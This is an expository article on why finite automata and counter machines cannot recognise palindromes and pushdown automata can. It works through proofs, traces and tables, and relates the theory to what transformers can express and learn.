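# Palindromes, Automata and Language Models: Why Finite Memory Fails, Why a Stack Works, and What Transformers Do

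## Palindromes, automata and transformers: the basic ideas

A palindrome is a string that reads the same backwards as forwards, such as abba. You can easily check one by comparing the letters at the two ends and moving inwards until you reach the middle. A finite automaton cannot check strings of every length, because it reads its input once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory, and so cannot store a long enough first half.

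The result belongs to formal language theory, which linguists and computer scientists have developed since the 1950s and which classifies problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Researchers now apply the same classification to neural networks, especially transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models. According to one common argument, a transformer cannot recognise palindromes because it calculates with numbers of limited precision, so it has only finitely many internal configurations and is therefore a finite automaton. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, cite theoretical work of this kind and infer that standard transformers cannot handle many languages that require unbounded memory. However, their own tests of current models found no such limit.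 Accuracy kept improving as the models used more computation, and the researchers attribute the remaining failures to inefficiency.

A cruder version of the argument starts from the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. A finite window with finitely many possible symbols at each place allows only finitely many inputs, which would make GPT a finite-state machine. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025), a web essay, presents this argument and the reply that, by the same logic, human beings are finite-state machines too, because the molecules in a brain have only finitely many possible arrangements. Judging where such arguments hold and where they fail requires exact definitions of the terms.

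### Strings, languages and recognisers

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is any set of strings. It may be infinite, and its strings need not mean anything. A recogniser is any device that takes a string and either accepts or rejects it. It recognises a language only if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every string outside it. A machine that accepts every string therefore accepts all palindromes, but the language it recognises is the set of all strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiments on these standard definitions.

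For a string w of the letters a and b, w^R means w reversed. The string is a palindrome if w = w^R. Thus abba is a palindrome, but abab is not, since its reverse is baba. Every palindrome of even length has the form ww^R, a first half followed by its mirror image; in abba, w is ab. Researchers also use a marked version, w#w^R, in which the symbol # shows the middle. For example, ab#ba has this form and ab#ab does not.

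The marker makes palindromes easier to recognize for any machine that reads from left to right, because it shows where the first half ends. Without the marker, the letters abba could be a complete palindrome or only the first half of abbaabba, which is also a palindrome.

A short grammar can describe an infinite language. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives a grammar with five rewriting rules for palindromes over the letters a and b. The placeholder P can be replaced by nothing, a, b, aPa or bPb. Producing abba takes three steps, from P to aPa to abPba to abba. The rules cannot produce abab, because every rule that adds two letters puts the same letter at both ends.

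### Finite automata, stacks and the Chomsky hierarchy

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The usual first example recognises parity, the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and "even" is both the start state and the only accepting state. The machine switches state when it reads a 1 and stays put when it reads a 0. On the input 1011 it moves to "odd", stays there, goes back to "even" and ends in "odd", so it rejects. (Some papers define parity with an odd number of 1s, which only swaps the accepting state.) The machine stores only one bit, however long the string is. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

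A stack is a store of unlimited height in which a machine can access only the top item, either pushing a new item on or popping the top one off. A finite automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and it chooses each move based on its state, the next input symbol and the top item. Letters leave a stack in the reverse of the order in which they arrived, which is the order the machine needs to check the second half of ab#ba. A counter holds only a single number that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero, so it can track how many letters have gone by but not their order.

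The Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, sorts languages into four classes. The memory requirements and most of the examples below follow Delétang and colleagues.

| Class | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Bit strings with an even number of 1s |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | States and an unlimited stack, top item only | Palindromes |
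| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | States and a tape of limited length, all of it accessible | Any string written twice, ww |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | States and an unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. The string abab is not a palindrome, but it belongs to the third example because it is ab written twice. A stack returns letters in reverse order, which is the wrong order for checking a copy. Within the context-free class, Butoi and colleagues list w#w^R as deterministic, meaning that a pushdown automaton can recognise it without ever having a choice of moves, and ww^R as context-free but not deterministic. The difference is that ww^R has no # to mark the middle.

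### How a transformer works

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. These are words or pieces of words in ordinary text, but in experiments with formal languages each letter is usually one token. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines it with a positional encoding, a set of numbers that depends on the token's position. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys these encodings. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position, while theoretical papers often use something simpler, such as the position divided by the length of the string.

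The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (no relation to the stack of a pushdown automaton). Each layer has two parts, and the first of them is attention, which lets one position collect information from others. From its own vector, a position computes a query q. Every position j offers a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The score of position j is sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of the key. A function named softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

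weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output is the average of the values with these weights. If only two positions are available, with scores 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Each such computation is called an attention head, and a layer runs several in parallel. The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. For proofs, theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, in which a head reads only the highest-scoring position, or the average of those that tie.

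Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the input, so positional encoding matters for recognizing palindromes. The strings abba and abab contain the same letters in the same numbers, but only abba is a palindrome. Suppose a transformer has no positional encoding, lets its heads attend to every position, and gives its answer from an extra symbol at the start of the input. It must then give the same answer for both strings, so it gets one of them wrong.

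In a language model, causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The network sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. At the last position, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

Unlike a finite automaton that reads letter by letter, a transformer can look back at any earlier token within its context window, so it does not have to compress the first half of the string into a fixed state. But an automaton takes one step for each letter, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The Chomsky hierarchy measures memory, so it does not capture this limit. In the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, the best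 transformer scored 52.0% on parity, a regular language, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 91.9% on sorting a sequence of small numbers, which they class as a context-sensitive task. Strobl and colleagues write that the classes that suit transformers cut across the Chomsky hierarchy.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise all regular languages, let alone all context-free ones. They then prove that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input length and receives enough blank padding symbols as working space. Neither result settles whether a fixed-depth transformer can recognise palindromes, because a whole class of languages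 may be out of reach only because of its hardest members.

Every finite set of strings is a regular language, since an automaton with enough states can have a path for each string. Palindromes of up to forty letters are therefore regular, and the impossibility result applies only when there is no length limit. Strobl and colleagues still defend the study of unbounded strings, because a fixed maximum would make many language classes identical, the maximum lengths that real models can handle keep growing, and some of the theoretical limits already appear on short strings. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) discusses a related case, a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that, under certain assumptions, a transformer cannot recognise correctly nested strings with two kinds of brackets once the strings are long enough. A small transformer that handles such strings up to some fixed length does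 not contradict the proof.

### Recognising, reversing and predicting

Experiments on palindromes come in three forms. A network may have to recognise palindromes, accepting abba and rejecting abab. It may have to reverse a string, turning abab into baba. Or it may have to predict the next token, as language models do.

The theorems are about recognition, but Delétang and colleagues tested reversal and other tasks that turn one string into another, because there is no general way to choose a finite set of wrong strings that would teach a classifier what to reject. In their set-up, the network reads the string and then as many blank tokens as the answer has letters, and it never sees its own output. Any string of a's and b's can be an input or an output, so the input and output languages are both regular, but a machine that reverses the string needs a stack.

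Butoi and colleagues object that such experiments give evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages. They instead train networks to accept or reject strings. Random strings are too easy to reject. At length forty, only about one in a million is a palindrome, and a network that compared just the three outermost pairs of letters would reject seven in eight of them. So half of their candidates for incorrect strings are correct strings with a few random edits, usually very few. The change of task affected the results. Transformers did better than recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state from letter to letter, at recognizing whether a string begins and ends with the same letter. Butoi and colleagues read the earlier experiments as showing the opposite.

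How much next-token prediction reveals about a network depends on whether the language has a marker. In the unmarked language, any string u can be extended to the palindrome uu^R, so a and b are always both valid next tokens, and the only informative prediction is whether the string may end. In the marked language, only b can follow ab#, then only a, then only the end. A network that predicts perfectly after the marker has in effect reversed w.

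Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, first define a language model informally as a collection of next-symbol probabilities, including one for the end of the string. The probability of a whole string is the product of these. This suggests that one model could both generate strings and judge them. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) objects that assigning a probability falls short of recognition because it doesn't produce a parse. That seems too strict, since a recogniser in the formal sense only has to accept or reject a string. A more practical problem is that products shrink with length, so a long palindrome can easily be less probable than a short non-palindrome. Strobl and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which is to set a threshold for each step and count a string as part of the model's language only if every symbol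 in it clears that threshold.

### Expressivity and learnability

Expressivity concerns whether some setting of a network's weights solves a task, and learnability concerns whether training finds such a setting. A proof that no such setting exists also rules out learning the task, but a proof that one exists doesn't show that training will find it.

Parity is a language that a transformer can recognise but may fail to learn. Strobl and colleagues list a 2022 construction by David Chiang and Peter Cholak of a transformer that recognises parity with ordinary softmax attention and a suitable positional encoding. So weights that solve the task exist, at least for that variant. Strobl and colleagues also report that transformers failed to learn parity in training even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Butoi and colleagues trained forty transformers on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols, used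 strings of up to 80 to choose among them, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best reached 60% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Recurrent networks of the same size reached 100%.

Tests on strings longer than any in the training data measure length generalisation, and are the closest an experiment can get to the unbounded languages of the theory. Many rules, including memorisation, fit the same short examples, and only tests on longer strings can distinguish them. Failing such a test does not prove that a network is incapable of the task. Delétang and colleagues, who trained 20,910 models, concede that where a network failed, suitable weights may exist that their training did not find.

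Deployed language models can also write out intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and reread them before answering, which neither notion covers when applied to a single pass through the network. Strobl and colleagues report that transformers with unlimited intermediate steps and enough numerical precision can compute anything a Turing machine can. Many deployed models can also run code, and a one-line program can check whether a string of any practical length is a palindrome.

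## Why a finite automaton cannot recognise palindromes

A finite automaton's only record of the first half of a string is its current state, which it must use to check every letter of the second half. When the halves are long enough, there are more possible first halves than states, so the automaton cannot distinguish them all.

### Two first halves in the same state

Take two different strings u and v, each k letters long, and suppose that an automaton is in the same state after reading u as after reading v. Its later moves depend only on this state and the letters still to come. If the next letters are u^R, the reverse of u, the automaton ends in the same state either way, so it accepts both uu^R and vu^R or rejects both. But uu^R is a palindrome and vu^R is not, because a palindrome of length 2k that ends in u^R must begin with u. The automaton therefore gets one of the two strings wrong.

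An automaton that is right about every string of length 2k therefore needs a separate state for each possible first half. With two letters in the alphabet there are 2^k of these. (With the 26 letters of English there are 26^k, which is already 11,881,376 for strings of ten letters.)

For k = 2 you can check the argument by hand. There are four possible first halves and four possible second halves:

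| First half | followed by aa | followed by ba | followed by ab | followed by bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | aaaa, yes | aaba, no | aaab, no | aabb, no |
| ab | abaa, no | abba, yes | abab, no | abbb, no |
| ba | baaa, no | baba, no | baab, yes | babb, no |
| bb | bbaa, no | bbba, no | bbab, no | bbbb, yes |

Each row has its "yes" in a different column, so no two first halves can share a state. An automaton with three states must end up in the same state after two of them. If those two are ab and ba, it accepts both abba and baba or rejects both, but only abba is a palindrome.

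For k = 20 there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible first halves. An automaton with a million states has slightly too few to tell them all apart, so it fails on at least one string of 40 letters. An automaton with a billion states fails on at least one string of 60 letters. Each thousandfold increase in the number of states adds about twenty letters to the length at which failure is certain.

The requirement looks much smaller in bits. Recording which of 2^20 states a machine is in takes 20 bits, so the machine needs one bit of memory for each letter of the first half. The proof rules out a memory that stays the same size while the strings get longer.

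### No two strings are interchangeable

The argument is a special case of a theorem by Anil Nerode, which *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) presents in a simplified form. Call two strings x and y equivalent for a given language if, for every string z, xz and yz are either both in the language or both outside it. By this theorem, a language is regular exactly when the strings over its alphabet fall into finitely many classes of equivalent strings. The number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for the language.

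Parity has two classes, the strings with an even number of 1s and the strings with an odd number, so its two-state automaton is as small as possible. For palindromes, by contrast, no two different strings are equivalent. The proof above covers strings of equal length, so suppose that x is shorter than y. If y does not begin with x, adding x^R to both makes a palindrome of x but not of y. If y does begin with x, let c be the letter that differs from the one after x in y. Adding cx^R to both then makes a palindrome of x but not of y. For example, if x is a and y is ab, then c is a, and adding aa gives aaa, which is a palindrome, and abaa, which is not.

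A machine that reads palindromes from left to right therefore needs a different state for every string it might have read so far. This also improves the bound a little. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k letters, counting the empty string, and continuations that keep the total within 2k letters can separate any two of them. An automaton that is correct on all strings of up to 40 letters thus needs at least 2,097,151 states.

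### The pumping lemma

Textbooks often prove the result with the pumping lemma instead, which Rabin and Scott proved in the same paper. Suppose that an automaton with r states accepts a string of r or more letters. By the time it has read the first r letters, it has made r + 1 visits to states, counting the start, so it must have visited some state twice. The letters it reads between those two visits form a loop. Deleting or repeating the loop leaves the automaton in the same state at the end of the string, so it must accept the resulting strings too.

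Suppose that an automaton with p states recognises palindromes and reads the string a^p b a^p, which is p copies of a, then one b, then p more copies of a. The automaton accepts this string because it is a palindrome. The loop lies within the first p letters, which are all a's, so deleting the letters read in the loop leaves fewer a's before the b than after it. The automaton still accepts the shorter string, although it is not a palindrome.

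With three states, for example, the string is aaabaaa. If the machine is in the same state after the first a and after the third, the loop is aa, and the machine also accepts abaaa.

Both proofs are correct, but the first better explains why palindromes are hard to recognise. The pumping argument uses the strings a^p b a^p, which test only whether a machine can count, and a single counter is enough to handle them. The same argument would work for a language in which the order of the letters made no difference. It also gives a much weaker bound. With these strings, it shows that an automaton needs at least 21 states for strings of up to 41 letters, while the first proof shows that it needs more than two million for strings of up to 40. Some non-regular languages also satisfy the pumping lemma, so the lemma cannot rule them out, whereas counting classes of equivalent strings always works because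 a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many of them.

Rabin and Scott use both methods to show that no automaton recognises the set of strings a^n b a^n (they write 0 and 1 for the letters). All of these strings are palindromes, but that alone does not prove that the set of all palindromes is non-regular, because a regular set can contain a non-regular one. For example, a one-state automaton recognises the set of all strings over a and b, which includes every string a^n b a^n.

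A small automaton can check that a string consists of some a's, one b and some more a's. The only palindromes of this shape are the strings a^n b a^n. Rabin and Scott show how to combine two automata into one that accepts exactly the strings both accept. So if palindromes were regular, the strings a^n b a^n would be regular too, and they are not.

### Fixed lengths, guessing and rereading

A finite automaton can recognise palindromes up to any fixed maximum length. Marked palindromes, such as ab#ba, give a simple example. On that input, the machine's states could stand for "nothing read yet", "read a", "read ab", then after the marker "expect ba", "expect a" and "expect nothing more". Any wrong letter sends the machine to a rejecting state that it never leaves. This design has 15 states for halves of up to two letters and 4,194,303 for halves of up to twenty.

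In *Automaticity III*, Glaister and Shallit study how many states an automaton needs if it only has to agree with a language on strings of up to n letters. Their upper limit, which comes from giving each string in the language its own path, is two more than the total length of the language's strings of up to n letters. There are 4,194,301 palindromes of up to 40 letters over a and b, with about 157 million letters in total, so the upper limit for them is about 157 million states. The smallest automaton for unmarked palindromes up to that length has between about 2.1 million and 157 million states.

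Letting the machine guess does not help. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at each step, and it accepts if any sequence of moves leads to an accepting state. For some languages it needs exponentially fewer states than a deterministic automaton. But Glaister and Shallit show that for palindromes of up to n letters it still needs at least 2^(n/2) states, with n/2 rounded down. For each first half u, the machine must have a state that it can reach by reading u and from which it can accept u^R. If it could also reach that state by reading a different first half v, it would accept vu^R, which is not a palindrome.

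Guessing does help a machine recognise that a string is *not* a palindrome, because it needs to find only one mismatched pair. It can guess how far in from the ends the pair lies, remember the first letter, skip ahead, and check that the second letter is different and the same distance from the end. For strings of up to 40 letters, 80 states are enough. Guessing one pair cannot establish that a string is a palindrome, because every pair has to match.

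Letting a finite automaton reread its input does not enable it to recognise palindromes. Rabin and Scott prove that automata that can move in both directions over the input recognise exactly the same languages as automata that read once from left to right. People check palindromes by going back and forth between the two ends, but a fixed number of states cannot record how far in from the ends the automaton has got when the input can be any length. If the length has a fixed maximum, rereading greatly reduces the number of states needed. An automaton that can reread has to remember only one letter and a position, and the number of states for this grows roughly as the square of the maximum length.

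The exponential bound applies to memory that a machine carries forward in a single pass, including the hidden state of a recurrent network if that state can take only a fixed number of values. It does not apply to a transformer's attention, because later positions can still access the earlier letters directly.

A finite automaton cannot recognise palindromes because there is no limit to how many letters it may have to remember before it can match them. The distance between matching letters is not the obstacle. A finite automaton can check that a string begins and ends with the same letter, however many letters lie between, because it has only one letter to remember.

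### Chomsky's mirror-image language

The argument goes back to 1956, when Chomsky asked in *Three Models for the Description of Language* what kind of grammar could generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. The simplest kind he considered is a finite automaton that produces a word each time it moves from state to state. He presented three languages that such a grammar cannot generate, and one of them consists of every string followed by its mirror image.

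Chomsky's proof relied on dependencies between positions. Changing the first letter of abba to b gives bbba, which is not a palindrome. Changing the last letter as well gives bbbb, which is a palindrome again. The first and last letters therefore depend on each other, and so do the two in the middle. A mirror-image string of 2m letters has m such pairs, one inside the other. He stated that a finite-state grammar needs at least 2^m states if its language contains a sentence with m dependencies. A language with no limit on m would then have no finite-state grammar.

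He then claimed that English is such a language. His examples were the frames "If S1, then S2", "Either S3, or S4" and "The man who said that S5, is arriving today", where each S is a sentence. Any of the frames can fill a slot in another, as in "If either the man who said that the road is closed is arriving today, or the train is late, then we should wait." Here "if" and "then" enclose "either" and "or", which enclose "man" and "is arriving". Chomsky concluded that English has parts with the properties of the mirror-image language, and so is not a finite-state language. He also published a shorter version in *Mechanical Translation*, an MIT progress report by Yngve, Applegate and colleagues, with a four-rule grammar for the mirror-image strings, much like the five-rule grammar for palindromes described earlier. The nested sentences are therefore evidence against describing English with finite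 automata, but not against describing it with grammars that have rules of this kind.

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum argues in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures* (2011) that Chomsky's 1956 proof was invalid as first stated, and that Chomsky changed the definitions when the paper was reprinted in 1965. A small example shows what was wrong with the original definition. Suppose a language consists of strings of a's and b's containing a single #, with a b before the # exactly when there is a b after it. In aaa#aaa, changing any letter on the left to b breaks this rule, and changing any letter on the right as well repairs it. By the 1956 definition this string has three dependencies, and longer strings can have any number. Yet an automaton with six states recognises the language, because it only has to keep track of whether a b has occurred.

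In a palindrome, by contrast, each letter on the left determines one particular letter on the right, and all 2^m combinations occur. The claim about the mirror-image language is therefore true, and the proof from first halves establishes it without defining dependency.

The claim about English has more serious problems. First, Pullum points out that the paired words do not need each other. For example, "If it rains, we stay at home" has no "then". Second, as described above, English could be regular even if it contains a non-regular set of nested sentences, just as the set of all strings over a and b is regular even though it contains the palindromes. A sound argument would have to use a finite automaton to pick out the nested sentences, as the pattern "some a's, one b, some more a's" picks out certain palindromes, and then show that the resulting set is not regular. Pullum doubts that Chomsky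 ever had such an argument. Pullum's criticism does not affect the theorem about palindromes, but it means that pointing to nested sentences is not enough to extend the theorem to English.

### The objection that every real machine is finite

People speak sentences of limited length and computers have limited memory, so it may seem pointless to prove that finite automata fail when strings can be arbitrarily long.

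Rabin and Scott had some sympathy with this view. They thought the Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, was too general to model actual computers accurately, and that the finite automaton was a better approximation to a physical machine. They noted that an existing machine may have billions of internal states, but that it matters to the theory only that the number is finite. However, an early definition in *Myhill, Church and Others*, a collection of reminiscences about the field, describes finite automata as an idealisation of existing machines that fits combination locks and cash registers fairly well and digital computers less well.

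In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Kornai argues that natural languages, viewed as sets of strings, are regular. He gives three arguments, based on parsimony, an early model of neurons, and linguistic evidence. He also derives explicit upper bounds on the number of states and concludes that finite-state parsers for natural languages would fit on the computers of his day.

Chomsky had anticipated the objection. He wrote that if we set a maximum length for English sentences, a finite-state grammar would exist, because a list of all the sentences counts as one. But this grammar would be "so complex as to be of little use or interest". In his view, linguists treat languages as infinite to keep their descriptions simple, and a grammar that can handle mirror images is more useful even if sentences do have a maximum length. He added that a grammar has to account for a speaker's ability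 to understand new sentences much longer than any they have heard before.

The five rewriting rules given earlier generate palindromes of every length, and they are much simpler than an automaton that handles only strings up to a maximum length. Such an automaton needs more than two million states for strings of up to 40 letters, more than two trillion for up to 80, and more states than there are atoms in the observable universe for up to 600. Its table of moves has to grow with every increase in the maximum length, although the rule "compare the two ends and move inwards" stays the same.

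A laptop is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. With 16 gigabytes of memory it can hold about 128 billion bits, so it has something like 2 to the power of 128 billion states. But this description doesn't explain how the laptop checks a palindrome, which it does with a short program. If a string is too long for the memory, you can add memory and run the same program again, whereas an automaton that has run out of states needs a new transition table.

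This reply is decisive for palindromes, because their definition sets no maximum length. It is less decisive for English, because how deeply speakers can nest their sentences is an empirical question, and if the depth is small, a finite-state description might not be so unwieldy. Kornai directly challenges Chomsky's claim that such a description would be too complex to be useful by putting bounds on the number of states.

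The difference between a list and a rule also matters for learning from examples. In *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, an introduction for language model researchers, Merrill (2021) points out that an automaton with a path for each string can fit any finite sample of labelled strings but does not generalise to new ones. The smallest automaton that fits the sample might generalise better, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in every case. If the examples are palindromes and non-palindromes, even that automaton will misclassify some longer string.

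## How a pushdown automaton recognises palindromes

A pushdown automaton can store the whole first half of the input, however long, on its stack. It pushes each letter as it reads it. At the middle, it switches to popping one letter for each letter it reads, as long as the two match.

### The rules and a trace

In *Pushdown Automata*, Hoogeboom and Engelfriet (2004) define a rule of a pushdown automaton by five things: the current state, the letter to read, the item on top of the stack, the next state, and the items that replace the top one. A rule may also read no letter. The palindrome machine needs three states, "push", "match" and "accept", and its stack starts with the symbol $, which marks the bottom.

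1. In "push", read a letter and put it on the stack.
2. In "push", go to "match" without reading anything.
3. In "push", read a letter, discard it and go to "match".
4. In "match", if the next letter is the same as the top item, read the letter and pop the item.
5. In "match", if the top item is $, go to "accept", which has no further moves.

Rule 3 is for palindromes of odd length, whose middle letter has no partner. The machine accepts a string if it can reach "accept" with every letter read. On abba it can do so like this:

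| Move | State | Letters left | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | push | abba | $ |
| Push a | push | bba | a$ |
| Push b | push | ba | ba$ |
| Change over | match | ba | ba$ |
| Match b | match | a | a$ |
| Match a | match | none | $ |
| Accept | accept | none | $ |

If the machine changes over at the same point in abab, the stack is again ba$, but the next letter is a. No rule applies, so this run fails. The machine could have changed over elsewhere, however, and it rejects abab only because all nine possible runs fail:

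| Changeover | Stack, top first | Letters left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first letter | $ | abab | Letters left over |
| After a | a$ | bab | b does not match a |
| After ab | ba$ | ab | a does not match b |
| After aba | aba$ | b | b does not match a |
| After abab | baba$ | none | Four items left on the stack |
| Discarding letter 1 | $ | bab | Letters left over |
| Discarding letter 2 | a$ | ab | a matches, then b is left over |
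| Discarding letter 3 | ba$ | b | b matches, then a stays on the stack |
| Discarding letter 4 | aba$ | none | Three items left on the stack |

If the machine has pushed u when it changes over, the stack contains u^R from top to bottom. The run succeeds only if the remaining letters are exactly u^R. A wrong letter stops it, too few letters leave items on the stack, and with too many the machine reaches the $ before the input ends. The machine therefore accepts exactly the strings of the form uu^R or ucu^R, where c is a single letter, and these are the palindromes. A string of n letters has 2n + 1 possible changeovers, but only the one in the middle can empty the stack just as the input ends, so each palindrome has exactly one successful run.

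### The grammar as a machine

The five rewriting rules given earlier are S → aSa | bSb | a | b | ε, where S is the placeholder and ε is the empty string. Hoogeboom and Engelfriet give a general method for converting such a grammar into a pushdown automaton with a single state. The stack starts with S on it. If the top item is a placeholder, the machine replaces it with the right-hand side of one of its rules. If the top item is a letter, the machine must read the same letter from the input and pop the item. It accepts if the stack is empty when the input ends.

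| Move | Letters left | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | abba | S |
| Apply S → aSa | abba | aSa |
| Match a | bba | Sa |
| Apply S → bSb | bba | bSba |
| Match b | ba | Sba |
| Apply S → ε | ba | ba |
| Match b | a | a |
| Match a | none | empty |

The rule S → aSa puts two a's on the stack. The machine matches the upper a with the input at once, and the lower a stays under the S until the machine reads the matching a. Each use of the rule thus amounts to one push in the first half of the input and one pop in the second. The rules S → a, S → b and S → ε switch the machine from pushing to popping at the middle.

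The method works for any context-free grammar, and any pushdown automaton can be converted into such a grammar. Pushdown automata therefore recognise exactly the context-free languages, a theorem that Hoogeboom and Engelfriet attribute to Chomsky, Evey and Schützenberger.

### What the guess means

Without a marker, the machine cannot tell from the input when it has reached the middle. The middle of every even-length palindrome lies between two equal letters, so such a pair is a hint, but in aaaaaa every adjacent pair is equal.

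The machine branches at every position and, like a nondeterministic finite automaton, needs only one branch to succeed. Theorists call this "guessing" the middle, though it involves no luck or probability. A program can imitate the machine by following all the branches at once. It doesn't need a separate stack for each branch, because each stack always holds some initial part of the input. One copy of the input and the height of each stack are enough.

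### With a marker, no guess is needed

In the marked language w#w^R, the symbol # marks the middle, so the machine doesn't have to guess where it is. The machine keeps rules 1, 4 and 5 but replaces rules 2 and 3 with a rule that moves it from "push" to "match" when it reads #. On ab#ba, it pushes a and b, reads #, then pops b and a.

This machine is deterministic because at most one rule applies in any situation. Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg point out in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* that a pushdown automaton can recognise marked palindromes in real time, taking one step for each symbol.

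### Why no deterministic machine can do without the marker

A finite automaton can always avoid guessing if it has enough extra states. This is not true of pushdown automata, and unmarked palindromes are the standard example. Hoogeboom and Engelfriet prove that no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise them, whatever method it uses. The obvious explanation is that a deterministic machine cannot detect when to stop pushing, but they call this "far from a rigorous proof", since some cleverer method might not need to detect this.

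Suppose a deterministic pushdown automaton recognised all palindromes. A finite automaton can check that a string consists of a's and one or two b's, with no b at either end and no two b's side by side. Running the two together gives a deterministic pushdown automaton, D, for the palindromes of this shape, which are the strings a^n b a^n and a^n b a^m b a^n.

We can now change D into a machine that accepts a string only if D accepts both the string and some shorter beginning of it. This takes a few extra states, which record whether D has accepted before and whether it has read a letter since. The new machine accepts aabaaabaa, because D also accepts aabaa, but it rejects aababaa. In general, it accepts the strings a^n b a^m b a^n in which m is at least n.

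But no pushdown automaton recognises that language. The proof uses a version of the pumping lemma for context-free languages. For each such language there is a length p such that every string in it of p or more letters contains two pieces, not both empty, within a single stretch of p letters. You can delete both pieces together and the remaining string is still in the language. This works because in a long derivation some placeholder must reappear inside its own expansion, and you can cut out the rules applied in between. For example, cutting S → bSb from the derivation of abba leaves aa.

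We use the string a^N b a^N b a^N, with N greater than p. If the deleted pieces include a b, the result has too few b's. If they contain only a's, they cannot come from both outer blocks, which are too far apart. So either the outer blocks now have different lengths, or only the middle block shrinks and becomes shorter than the outer ones. Every possible deletion therefore gives a string outside the language, so the language is not context-free and D cannot exist.

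The argument does not apply to the guessing machine because it can use different runs to accept a string and a longer string that starts with it. The run that accepts aabaa switches from pushing to popping at the b and then empties its stack, while the run that accepts aabaaabaa is still pushing at that b. A deterministic machine would have to accept both strings with the same run.

A marker helps a deterministic pushdown automaton recognise palindromes only if it is in the middle of the string. Hoogeboom and Engelfriet show that an end marker does not enlarge the class of languages that these automata recognise.

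### Why counting is not enough

A single counter is equivalent to a stack with only one kind of item, where the only information is the stack's height. This is enough to recognise the strings a^n b^n, which are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) were interested in counters because some recurrent networks can learn to use their memory as one. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, they give a three-state machine that adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and rejects if an a follows a b. On aabb the counter goes to 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the machine accepts.

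Several counters can recognise some languages that a stack cannot. Weiss and colleagues use two counters for a^n b^n c^n, which is not context-free. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. Merrill (2020) concludes in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* that the languages of real-time counter machines do not fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy, since they include a^n b^n c^n d^n but not palindromes.

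The proof for palindromes goes back to Fischer and colleagues and resembles the one for finite automata. Suppose a machine has q states and c counters, and each counter changes by at most one at each step. After n steps a counter holds a number between −n and n, so the machine has at most q(2n + 1)^c configurations, where a configuration is the state together with the values of all the counters. But there are 2^n first halves of n letters. When 2^n exceeds this bound, two different first halves u and v must lead to the same configuration. The machine then gives the same answer for uu^R and vu^R, although only uu^R is a palindrome.

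With ten states, one counter and first halves of ten letters, there are at most 10 × 21 = 210 configurations for 1,024 first halves. Some configuration must then be shared by at least five of them, so the machine is wrong about some string of 20 letters. More states or more counters only postpone the failure:

| States | Counters | Shortest first half at which failure is certain | Configurations, at most | First halves |
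|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 letters | 170 | 256 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 letters | 7,290 | 8,192 |
| 10 | 5 | 34 letters | about 15.6 billion | about 17.2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 26 letters | 53 million | about 67 million |

A stack escapes this bound because after n letters it can hold any of 2^n different strings, one for each first half.

A marker in the middle doesn't help a counter machine, as Weiss and colleagues note, because the hard part is storing the first half, not finding where it ends. Guessing doesn't help either. If the successful runs on uu^R and vv^R pass through the same configuration at the middle, the machine can start with the run on vv^R and finish with the run on uu^R, and so accept vu^R.

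Giving a counter machine more time helps very little. A machine with q states and c counters that takes T steps over the first half has at most q(2T + 1)^c configurations. If T is 100n, or even n^3, this number grows more slowly than 2^n, so no counter machine that reads its input once recognises palindromes in linear time. For marked palindromes of length n, Fischer and colleagues calculate that a machine with c counters needs at least about 2^(n/(2c)) steps.

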